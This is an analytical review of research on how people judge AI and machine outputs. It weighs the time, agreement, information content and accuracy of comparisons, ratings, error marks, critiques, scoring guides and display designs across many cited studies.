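Crowd workers may benefit from comparisons because they start without a settled standard, so professional raters are a harder test of whether comparisons help. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three settings. In the first, they used MQM to mark the type and severity of errors in a single translation. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they only said which of two translations was better, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The same three people judged each document in all three settings.

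| Measure | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Consistency of error marking, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Consistency of error marking, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
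| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

The paper's summary says that the side-by-side settings achieved higher agreement. All four figures were higher, but the gain for plain comparison was 0.02 in one language pair and less than 0.01 in the other. The only sizable increase came from combining comparison with error marks for English–German. The limitations section says that the side-by-side settings "do not significantly increase" agreement among experts, which seems the better reading.

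The clearest benefit was consistency. When two translations contained the same error, raters who saw them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other. Seeing them together made this much rarer. Consistency also rose between translations that raters had not seen together, from 46% to 64% for English–German. Song and colleagues think the side-by-side work sharpened raters' standards in general. But they collected the one-at-a-time judgments in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so another year of practice could also explain some of the rise.

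Song and colleagues estimate that plain comparison costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, though the estimate appears in a footnote without timings. Presumably most of the saving comes from leaving out the error marks. The study had no setting in which raters gave a simple score to one translation, so it doesn't show whether comparing costs less than rating.

The three settings still led to nearly the same decisions. For Chinese–English, all three ranked every pair of systems the same way. For English–German, plain comparison reversed the order of one closely matched pair, but the difference was not statistically significant, and raters had called many of those translations ties. Agreement in the side-by-side settings was highest on the shortest passages. Song and colleagues suspect that weighing several qualities of two long texts at once overloads people.

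### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that ratings and comparisons often lead to different verdicts, so a developer's choice between them may affect more than effort and noise. Thirteen crowd workers scored single chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers checked whether each pair's scores implied the same verdict as the direct comparison.

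| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| The scores tie, but the comparison has a winner | 27.5% |
| The comparison is a tie, but the scores have a winner | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a disagreement rate of about 60%. Three quarters of that disagreement comes from ties, which are common on a seven-point scale when most answers are decent. Ratings and comparisons pick opposite winners for one pair in seven.

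Different people also used the two formats, so some of the disagreement is ordinary disagreement between raters. The study compared one worker's choices with the majority view of three others who had used the same comparison format, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63%, so ratings disagreed with comparisons about as much as one worker disagreed with others doing the same task. This is imperfect evidence that the format makes no difference, because the table is based on pooled judgments, which should be steadier than one person's. But the effect of the format must be far smaller than the 60% figure suggests.

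Bansal and colleagues believe people attend to different qualities when scoring answers than when comparing them. That is plausible, but the cases they describe conflict. In one, people gave a dense answer a higher score but favored accuracy when comparing. In another, people who compared answers liked the dense one, while people who scored them marked it down.

The researchers also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. Human judges then evaluated the selected answers against those of a reference model. When the judges made comparisons, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.0 with the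 rating-trained one. A developer who tests a reward model only in the format that trained it may therefore overestimate its advantage over a model trained in the other format.

### Scoring several outputs together

Raters can also score several outputs side by side, which gives them a point of reference and still records how much better one output is than another. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested this in *RankME* on short texts from three language-generation systems. Workers scored texts relative to a reference text with a fixed score, giving double the number to a text twice as good. Agreement on overall quality, measured by a correlation that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.68 with this method and 0.41 with an ordinary six-point scale. Agreement on naturalness was 0.42 with this method and 0.12 with the six-point scale.

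Those figures come from a version of the study in which workers judged one quality per task. When workers judged naturalness, informativeness and overall quality together on one screen, agreement on overall quality was only 0.10 with the new method and 0.02 with the six-point scale. Asking about each quality separately therefore improved agreement more than changing the scale did, but it required showing each text three times.

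Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, showed workers five items on a screen and asked them to score each from 0 to 100. Their method, EASL, picks an item whose score is still uncertain and shows it with items that seem similar. In a test on how common 150 English verbs are, two scores per item under EASL ranked the verbs about as accurately as three ordinary ratings. On political statements, four EASL scores per item were about as accurate as six ordinary ratings. EASL reduced the number of judgments, but the time saved may be smaller, because a worker who consults the other four items may well take longer on each one. The researchers assumed that each item takes five seconds in either format and paid one cent per item. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from seeing items together and how much from choosing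 them well.

The same experiment exposed a weakness of pure comparisons. On a scale from very conservative (0) to very liberal (100), the reference labels put "democrats are corrupt" at 0 and "the republicans are useless" at 100. EASL gave them 7 and 92, while scores reconstructed from comparisons alone were 30 and 76. Comparisons put the statements in the right order, but they can't show how close an item is to the end of the scale, or whether every statement in a set is liberal.

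A more recent study, *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that rating with a simple slider gives results similar to those from many comparisons. The researchers ranked product reviews by repeatedly asking workers to pick the most positive and most negative of four, then tested less laborious methods against that ranking. They also cite an earlier finding that choosing the best and worst of a set takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. But judging how positive a review sounds is easy, and people widely share a scale for it. When workers used the slider to score replies in a conversation, their scores correlated with one another at only about 0.3.

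### Information per judgment

Measuring these results in bits makes them easier to combine. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A judgment with N equally likely answers can carry at most log₂N bits.

| Judgment | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison without ties | 2 | 1 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 |
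| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 |

A ranking of four answers yields six pairs for training but fewer than six bits of information. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, A must rank above C, so that pair adds no information. Six separate yes-or-no answers could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those form a consistent order. Treating the six pairs as independent comparisons overstates how much information the rater provided.

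The estimate of 2.8 bits per rating is also optimistic, because raters would have to use all seven points equally often to reach it. About 80% of the ratings in the study by Bansal and colleagues were above 4. If raters used only 5, 6 and 7, a rating would carry at most 1.6 bits.

Errors reduce these figures sharply. If a comparison is wrong with probability e, and the errors are random, it carries

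1 + e log₂e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. That is 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%, 0.28 at 20%, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%. Cutting errors from 20% to 10% is worth almost as much as doubling the number of labels. A rater who skims to save time can easily lose more information per hour than they gain.

How much of the information is usable depends on its purpose. A reward model trained on pairs needs the order of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a rater takes 10 seconds to read a prompt, 40 to read an answer and 10 to decide. One comparison then takes 100 seconds, and two ratings on separate screens take 120, because the rater reads the prompt and makes a decision twice. If comparisons are wrong 20% of the time, ratings provide as much information per hour only if they put no more than about 17% of pairs in the wrong order. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, scores produced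 more errors than comparisons. With two answers per prompt, comparing therefore probably takes less rater time for the same amount of information.

With four answers per prompt, the advantage shifts to separate ratings, which take 240 seconds in total. Comparing all six pairs on separate screens takes 600 seconds, and even the most efficient sorting procedure can need five comparisons, or 500 seconds. If we treat the six pairs as independent in both cases, which is only roughly right, the ratings could misorder about 30% of pairs and still match comparisons that are wrong 20% of the time. Ranking all four answers on one screen would take 230 seconds if the rater needed a minute to sort them. It would avoid the problem of drifting standards, but the load on the rater's memory might cause more errors. Scoring all four on one screen would take similar effort and would also show how large the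 differences are. A display that helps raters spot differences would change all these times.

Comparisons compete better with ratings when an algorithm chooses the pairs. Mohankumar and Khapra looked for the best of several text-generation systems, using 13 sets of existing human judgments. Concentrating the comparisons on informative pairs of systems cut the number needed by 80% compared with spreading them evenly. With 28 paraphrasing systems, the number fell from about 825,000 to 24,000. The method identifies only the best system, and, as with active learning in general, the saving in hours would be smaller than the saving in labels.

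A comparison is a poor way to decide whether to accept a single output, however quickly a person can make it, because the better of two answers may still be unusable. A thumbs up or down also gives at most one bit of information, but that bit records whether the person finds the output acceptable, and they have to read only one output to give it.

Theory can't supply a general break-even point. Shah and colleagues proved that the error of the final estimates shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgments are added, so the format with sufficiently lower noise will give more accurate estimates. But their upper and lower limits for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, which is too wide to determine how much lower the noise must be for a particular task. They advise running a small pilot in both formats on items with known answers and measuring the noise in each. Timing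 the pilot, per answer read as well as per click, would also show how long each format takes, which the break-even calculation requires.

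## What do error marks and critiques cost, and what do they add?

Error marks and critiques record reasons that a comparison leaves out, but the time they add varies widely. The extra detail made a judgment take 9% longer in one study and about six times as long in another.

Splitting a rater's time into reading, deciding and reporting explains much of this variation. Reading means taking in the prompt, the answers and any source documents. Deciding means weighing them up, and reporting means entering the result as a click, a highlight or a paragraph.

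| Format | Reading | Deciding | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two answers | One overall choice | One click |
| Error marking | One answer, closely | One decision per passage | A highlight for each fault, often with a type |
| Critique | One answer, often with a second look | What to mention, and why it matters | One or more sentences |
| Scoring guide | One answer, searched again for each criterion | One decision per criterion | One score per criterion |

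Highlighting an error adds a smaller percentage to the rating time when the answers take longer to read. Suppose again that a rater takes 10 seconds to read a prompt, 40 to read each of two answers and 10 to decide. If highlighting an error takes another 15 seconds, the total rises from 100 seconds to 115, or by 15%. If each answer takes only 5 seconds to read, the same highlight raises the total from 30 seconds to 45, or by 50%.

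In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate a caption and were not significantly faster when comparing captions. The paper's explanation is that comparing roughly doubled the reading, which masked any time saved in deciding.

In practice, reading and deciding overlap. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 crowd workers compare chatbot answers that stayed blurred except where the worker pointed the mouse. In 54% of trials, workers went back to a section they had already left. They returned to the answer they eventually chose more often than to the one they rejected (38% of trials against 25%), perhaps to confirm the choice. They also tended to skip the later parts of answers. A rater who has to mark faults can't skip text so easily, so error marking may add reading time as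 well as reporting time.

### Marking passages in long answers

The best evidence that marks can add little time comes from a study of text-span feedback that CH-Wang and colleagues published in December 2025. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted passages and ticked reasons. The researchers think the difference was small because even choosing an answer required annotators to read a difficult query and two long answers and work out their reasons.

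That seems right, but 36 extra seconds is still surprisingly little. Annotators marked about five passages per answer and ticked nearly four reasons for each passage. A pair of answers therefore took roughly ten highlights and forty ticks, or less than a second per action if all of them were added to the usual work. Unless the two timings came from different people or items, the marking must have replaced some of the reading or deciding in a plain comparison. Perhaps annotators who had just marked ten passages didn't need to look back before choosing.

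The marks also produce more training data. Llama 3.1 8B, the language model that wrote the answers, rewrites an answer to fix one disliked passage at a time. The researchers pair each version with the one before it and label the newer version as better. With 4.7 disliked passages per answer, two answers give 9.4 pairs, and the annotator's choice between the two answers adds one more, for a total of 10.4. Dividing 455 seconds by 10.4 gives about 44 seconds per training pair, against 419 for a plain comparison.

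CH-Wang and colleagues themselves caution against simply counting pairs. All ten come from one person's reading of one query, so if the annotator misunderstood it, the mistake can affect every pair. Successive versions also share most of their text, and the labels rest on the assumption that each rewrite is an improvement. A formula from survey statistics shows how much this could matter:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

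Here n is the number of pairs, ρ is the correlation between errors in pairs from the same reading, and n_eff is the number of independent pairs that would give as much information. The values of ρ below are illustrative.

| ρ | Effective pairs per reading | Seconds per effective pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 249 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 414 |

Even these figures rest on the assumption that a model learns as much from a rewritten pair as from a human comparison. Training a model on each kind of pair is a better test. The researchers did this with Llama 3.1 8B, and four people judged the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The table gives the models' Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess.

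| Pairs used for training | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| Two original answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
| An answer and the version with its first fault fixed | 277 | 1525 |
| An answer and the version with all faults fixed | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive versions, reduced to a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive versions, all of them | 1,303 | 1634 |

The best model trained on rewrites beat the model trained on plain comparisons about 73% of the time, a lead of 169 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 81% (4 to 247 points), so the size of the gain is very uncertain. A much larger set of comparisons by an automated judge gave a lead of between 207 and 291 points. The models trained on rewrites also had an extra round of training on the finished answers, but that round brought no improvement by itself.

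Cutting the successive pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the score by only 14 points, a difference well within the noise. Most of the gain from the extra 36 seconds therefore came from better pairs rather than more of them, so the ninefold saving per pair matters little.

Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a chance-corrected 0.47) but hardly at all on the exact passages they marked or the reasons they gave. The researchers point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything, so one person might well endorse another's marks. This is a fair defense of the marks people made, but it also means that the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a passage is fine.

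### Earlier claims that detail costs nothing

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that detailed feedback takes no more time or money than comparisons. Their crowd workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or false passages in an answer, noted missing information, and wrote a corrected version. Both this task and comparisons took about 6 minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average.

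The claim that marking errors and comparing answers take equal time holds only per question. Workers who marked errors spent 6 minutes on one answer, while those who compared answers spent the same time reading four and judging all six pairs, or 1.5 minutes per answer. Some of the 6 minutes spent on marking also went into rewriting, so the study doesn't show how long marking alone would take.

Two workers agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant or repetitive in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92%, and on whether an answer was complete in 85%. Since three quarters of the answers were incomplete, chance alone would produce about 63% agreement on completeness, so the chance-corrected agreement is near 0.6, which is still respectable. Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed more on each kind of error than on comparisons, and attribute this to the more concrete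 definitions. As in the later study, workers rarely agreed on exactly where a faulty passage began and ended.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The model for missing information picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while a reward model trained on overall preferences matched the human choice in 57.2% of pairs. These are different tasks, and the completeness labels came from comparing answers with the workers' corrected versions, so the gap doesn't directly measure the value of detailed feedback. When judges compared the final language models on 200 questions, they preferred the one trained on marks 61 times (30.5%) and the one trained on comparisons 49 times (24.5%), and called the rest ties. That difference could easily be chance. However, the model trained on marks made fewer errors of each marked kind.

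Later work was less encouraging. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for AI-generated images. Some learned directly from people's overall scores. Others first learned up to twelve separate qualities, such as whether an image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined them. The simpler models predicted people's scores better, even before the researchers counted the extra work of collecting twelve labels per image. But an AI supplied the labels for the separate qualities, and it may have judged them differently from people. When people compared images selected by the two kinds of reward model, they preferred each about a quarter of the time and were unsure the rest of the time.

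In a second experiment, which helps explain the result, Collins and colleagues defined a "good" image by a rule based on three known qualities. Reward models that learned those three qualities beat a model that learned only the final verdict. Adding other qualities made little difference, but learning only qualities outside the rule made the reward model much worse. In real use, developers aren't given a list of the qualities behind people's preferences.

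The study also timed people as they judged which of two images was better. An overall judgment took 52.7 seconds on average, while judging which was funnier took 12.8 and judging distortion took 56.1. Asking about all eight image qualities separately would take 186 seconds, about three and a half times as long as asking for one overall judgment. That total includes looking at the same images eight times, so asking all eight questions on a single screen would probably be quicker.

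*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) found that simulated robots could learn faster when the rater also marked the moments that mattered for each comparison. The rater was a program, so we don't know how much effort the marking would take a person.

### Reasons in words

Explaining a choice aloud can take much longer than making it. He and colleagues had 32 professional annotators make 4,200 comparisons of chatbot answers. A comparison took just under a minute, measured with the 30-second idle rule described earlier. The annotators then watched a replay of their own clicks and mouse movements and explained their reasoning, which took another 275 seconds when they had judged helpfulness and 309 when they had judged harmlessness. The explanation times are recording lengths, so they may include pauses that the idle rule excludes. The researchers describe the mental effort as substantial and let people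 stop after every ten items, but they did not use a workload questionnaire.

Much of the contrast with the text-span study comes from the length of the initial reading. Five minutes of talk would have added about 70% to a 419-second comparison. The procedure also matters, because CH-Wang's annotators could mark passages while reading, whereas He's had to revisit a judgment they had already made. Reasons given afterwards can't make the original choice more careful and may be partly rationalization.

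The recordings helped modestly. He and colleagues gave a language model examples of one annotator's past judgments and had it predict that person's choices on new items. Adding the spoken reasons raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. The best setup reached 58.1% for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness. On average, though, the method did not significantly beat guessing each annotator's most frequent answer.

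Written critiques can be much quicker if they are short. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators commented on problems in stories, taking a median of 82 seconds per example. The comments averaged 56.5 characters, or about ten words, which take perhaps 15 seconds to type, so most of the time presumably went on reading and thinking. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) set pay using estimates of seven to ten minutes to write the explanations for one logic question and one minute to check an explanation. This gap is one reason to have an AI write critiques for people to check.

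Practice may reduce the extra time it takes to give a rationale. Kutlu and colleagues, in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), collected 10,000 judgments of how relevant web pages were to a search topic. Asking for a rationale made the judgments more reliable, and workers who were used to the task needed almost no extra time.

Critiques can also be used for more than scoring. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), three to five annotators wrote feedback on each task, and other people edited the answers to address it. *HelpSteer3* used the feedback and edits to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits answers. A set of comparisons could not have supported this training.

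### Scoring guides

A rubric breaks quality into a list of criteria, so the rater has to check an answer for each one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics written by legal experts against plain comparisons. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 practicing lawyers evaluated them.

| Measure | Scoring guide | Comparison |
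|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Median time | 4.73 minutes per document | 1.92 minutes per pair |
| Pairs put in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |

Ordering two documents with the guide means scoring both, which would take about nine and a half minutes, five times as long as comparing them directly. The guide was also barely better than guessing. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, documents of different quality received the same score.

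But less than two minutes is little time to compare two legal documents, and the lawyers may have relied on length, since the better documents were usually longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker documents to reverse which was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that share, comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, close to the guide's 54%. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a thorough legal analysis often needs more words, and length may have helped the guide's scores too.

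The reference labels were also rough. They record the quality Claude was told to produce, and another AI model, GPT-5.4, preferred the "excellent" document to the "good" one only 69% of the time. The study still gives reason not to assume that a more detailed form produces a more accurate judgment. A developer can learn from a guide, but not from a comparison, which criterion a document failed.

### When the extra reporting pays for itself

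When rater hours are limited, a richer judgment has to be worth as many plain ones as the same time would buy.

| Richer judgment | Plain alternative | Times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on two long answers, plus a choice (CH-Wang and colleagues) | One comparison | 1.1 |
| Eight image qualities, asked separately (Collins and colleagues) | One overall judgment | 3.5 |
| Marks and a correction for one answer (Wu and colleagues) | One answer's share of a four-answer task | 4 |
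| Guide scores for two documents (Yang and colleagues) | One comparison | 4.9 |
| A choice plus spoken reasons (He and colleagues) | One comparison | 5.8 to 6.5 |

The error marks at the top of the table could be worth the extra time even if the developer discarded them, because the effort of marking might make the judgment more accurate. By the formula for information per judgment, a comparison that is wrong 20% of the time carries 0.28 bits. If marking lowered the error rate to just under 19%, the judgment would carry 9% more information, enough to make up for the extra time. Greater accuracy could never make up for the time taken by the spoken reasons at the bottom of the table. The judgment would have to carry six times as much information, about 1.7 bits, and a choice between two answers can't carry more than one bit. Spoken reasons are therefore worth collecting only if the developer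 has a use for the reasons themselves.

Reporting errors is therefore most likely to be worth the effort when the answers are long and the rater can mark them during the first reading. Marking was the slowest format in the study by Koppol and colleagues, where there was little to read. The training method must also be able to use the marks, and they must cover qualities that affect people's preferences.

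Extra detail is more useful when more plain judgments would add little. In the experiments by He and colleagues, going from four example judgments to eight improved average accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for harmlessness and not at all for helpfulness. Adding reasons produced a larger gain, though still a small one. Extra detail is also more useful when suitable items are scarce, since a developer with only 30 legal tasks can't use the hours saved by skipping the detail to judge new ones.

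The developer's goal matters too. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) analyzes how to divide a budget between detailed labels and cheaper labels that merge several qualities into one. In that model, K is the number of qualities, and λ rises as the merged labels become cheaper or more precise relative to the detailed ones. Merged labels save nothing unless λ is greater than K. Above that point, the largest possible saving, as a share of the budget, is

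G = 1 − (√((K − 1)(λ − 1)) + 1)²/(Kλ)

With five qualities and a λ of 10, G is 2%, and it can never reach 20%, however little effort the merged labels take. Merged labels can't supply the detail about the other four qualities. This limit applies to a developer who needs to predict each quality separately, for instance to weigh factual accuracy more heavily in a medical product. A developer who only needs to know which answer people prefer overall can do without that detail and spend the hours on more comparisons.

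## Can a better display make judgments faster or more accurate?

Error marks and critiques require raters to report more, but a new display can change what raters look at without changing the question or the permitted answers. Raters spend much of their time reading when they compare long answers, so a display that makes reading easier could save time, prevent errors, or both. Few experiments isolate the effect of the display, because researchers who build a new one often also change the question or the order of the items.

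### Splitting answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes close to isolating the effect of the display on comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 splits each sentence of two long answers into short claims that each contain one piece of information, keeping the original words where it can. The screen lists these claims and keeps the full answers visible. A second model reads each claim together with the conversation and scores its relevance from 0 to 1, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler gray. The software links claims from the two answers that have similar meanings, and GPT-4 labels each link with a keyword. When the rater points at a claim, the screen highlights the linked claims from the other answer.

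For the train question, the software would probably link "The train arrives at 17:05" in answer A with "The train arrives at 16:55" in answer B. A rater would see immediately that the answers contradict each other, but would still have to calculate the arrival time to find out which is right.

The researchers recruited 160 crowd workers. Each judged which answer was more helpful in ten pairs, five shown on the new screen and five on a plain one. The pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset, from which the researchers had removed short answers, pairs whose answers differed greatly in length, and questions that needed special knowledge. They also excluded participants who spent less than ten seconds per response.

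Accuracy rose from 61.6% on the plain screen to 66.3% on the new one (p = 0.03), a gain of about 38 correct answers out of 800. Each judgment took 18 seconds longer on average. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly half a point to nine points for the accuracy gain, so the display probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out the most certain participants, leaving 138 people. They conclude that the display mainly helps people who are unsure. That makes sense, and some participants said they would use it for complex questions and the plain screen for simple ones. But people rated their certainty while using the two screens, so the display may have affected who counted as unsure.

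In a smaller test of which feature mattered, 36 people each judged three pairs with the full display, three without the links, and three without the relevance shading.

| Version | Accuracy | Correct answers, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Full display | 66.7% | 72 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 71 |
| Without relevance shading | 63.0% | 68 |

The differences are one answer and four answers, which are far too few to rank the features. The test also had no plain screen for comparison, so it can't show whether splitting the text into claims helps by itself.

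Shi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model scored either whole answers or separate claims. The simulated rater chose between the totals using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score difference multiplied by a number β, which is low for a careless rater. Splitting answers into claims helped most when β was low, which matches the finding about unsure participants. However, the paper's formula adds the claim scores, although the text describes an average. If the scores were added, many small differences could add up to a large one. At a β of 1, a difference of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Simulated raters who used claims may therefore have looked more careful partly because their scores were on a larger scale.

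### How good are the reference labels?

Accuracy in this study means agreement with the labels that crowd workers chose for Anthropic's dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how Anthropic collected the data, reports that the company's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, even researchers agreed with one another in only 73% of cases in an earlier project on summaries. Raters who match the dataset 66% of the time may therefore have little room to improve.

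Random mistakes in the labels would make a good display look less useful than it is. If a share w of the labels is wrong and a rater's true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

w + (1 − 2w)a

If a fifth of the labels were wrong, measured accuracies of 61.6% and 66.3% would correspond to true accuracies of about 69% and 77%, a gain of nearly eight points instead of 4.7.

Shared biases are more worrying because they could make the display seem to improve judgments when it doesn't. For example, the original crowd workers may have favored answers that seemed packed with facts. A list of claims makes that quality easier to see, so new raters could agree more with the old labels without judging any better. The display could also distract raters from qualities that no single claim contains. Shi and colleagues say the design is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style, and one participant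 warned that a rater might analyze the claims without reading the text as a whole.

### Comparing the display with a majority vote

A developer who wants more accurate labels can also keep the plain screen and ask three people. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case in which all three raters are right, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly two are. With p at 0.616, the terms are 0.234 and 0.437, so the majority is right 67.1% of the time, slightly more often than one rater with the new display. If a plain comparison takes t seconds, the vote takes 3t seconds of rater time and the new display takes t + 18, so the new display takes less time whenever t is more than nine seconds.

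The next table uses the formula for information per judgment to show the trade-off more clearly. It assumes that a plain comparison takes one minute, about the mean in the study by He and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy | Rater time per pair | Bits per pair | Bits per rater hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain screen, one rater | 61.6% | 60 seconds | 0.039 | 2.4 |
| New display, one rater | 66.3% | 78 seconds | 0.078 | 3.6 |
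| Plain screen, three raters vote | 67.1% | 180 seconds | 0.086 | 1.7 |

When raters are only a little better than guessing, a small gain in accuracy greatly increases the information in each label. The new display doubles that information, which would justify the extra 18 seconds for any comparison that normally takes longer than about 18 seconds. The three-rater vote yields less information per hour than one rater using the plain screen, because the three raters could have labeled different pairs. Voting makes more sense when pairs are scarce or when the developer needs a trustworthy label for each one, as in a test set.

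The calculation also overestimates the vote's accuracy, because raters often make the same mistakes. Suppose that on a share c of the pairs, all three people react to the same feature and give the same answer, and that they judge the remaining pairs independently. Voting doesn't improve accuracy on the shared pairs, so the vote's overall accuracy falls to 66.0% if c is 20% and to 64.3% if c is 50%. Once c passes about 14%, the vote is less accurate than one person using the new display.

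On some pairs of answers, majority voting makes judgments less accurate. If A is the better answer but B's friendly tone misleads most raters, so that only 40% choose A, a majority of three raters will choose A about 35% of the time.

Votes can still help in practice. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) cites an earlier project in which taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. This gain is about the same size as the one in the example, though it is in agreement rather than accuracy. The project's researchers still collected only about one label per comparison because they wanted more comparisons.

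A developer could combine the methods by having three people vote using the new display. If their errors were independent, accuracy would reach about 74%. The real figure would probably be lower, because people who see the same claims in dark type and the same ones in gray are more likely to miss the same thing.

### When software chooses what stands out

DxHF shades claims using a model's relevance scores. If the model gave a low score to "the walk leaves no margin", raters might skip the most useful claim in answer A. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the display could bias raters in this way. To reduce the risk, they kept the claims in their original order by default and left the full text on screen, but they did not test how raters respond to inaccurate shading.

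An experiment with highlighted text suggests that the risk is serious. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the question. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to math or reading questions, with two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw answers with the highlights removed.

| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
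|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights made people about a quarter faster and much more willing to accept an answer. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, also fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, although this estimate uses group averages. The highlights didn't indicate whether an answer was right, but they may have made it look carefully grounded in the question even when its reasoning was wrong.

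Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise accuracy across a whole dataset, because models are usually right. With these figures, that holds only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. Even then, reviewers would let through more of the wrong answers, which they are there to catch.

The danger should be smaller when people compare two answers, because emphasizing parts of both doesn't automatically favor either. It would return if the software handled one answer better than the other, for example by splitting a plainly written answer into clear claims and a complicated one into confusing fragments.

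Software can also leave out part of the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. One group of 54 had the full article, while another 54 saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted answer's wording. A third group read an AI's opinion of the answer, which is advice rather than a display.

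People given three paragraphs took 33.0 seconds per correct judgment, compared with 45.8 for those given the full article. Their workload, averaged over four NASA-TLX scales that ran from 0 to 20, was 9.7 compared with 11.6. Their accuracy was 83.1% compared with 85.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, people with the paragraphs accepted only 65% of the answers, although 70% were correct. Perhaps they rejected answers they couldn't confirm from those paragraphs. The gap in accuracy was larger for answers that drew on several parts of an article, though it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Three paragraphs are enough to check where a study took place, but they may not contain everything needed to check a list of threats to a species.

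### Making reasoning easier to follow

The largest gain from a display comes from a task in which every step can be checked. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 students ten solutions to school math problems. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the faulty step. Each student used one of four displays of the same reasoning.

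| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time, with colored numbers | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdicts are weaker evidence than they appear because nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, higher than the score for any of the four displays. A display could therefore have raised the score just by making students more suspicious.

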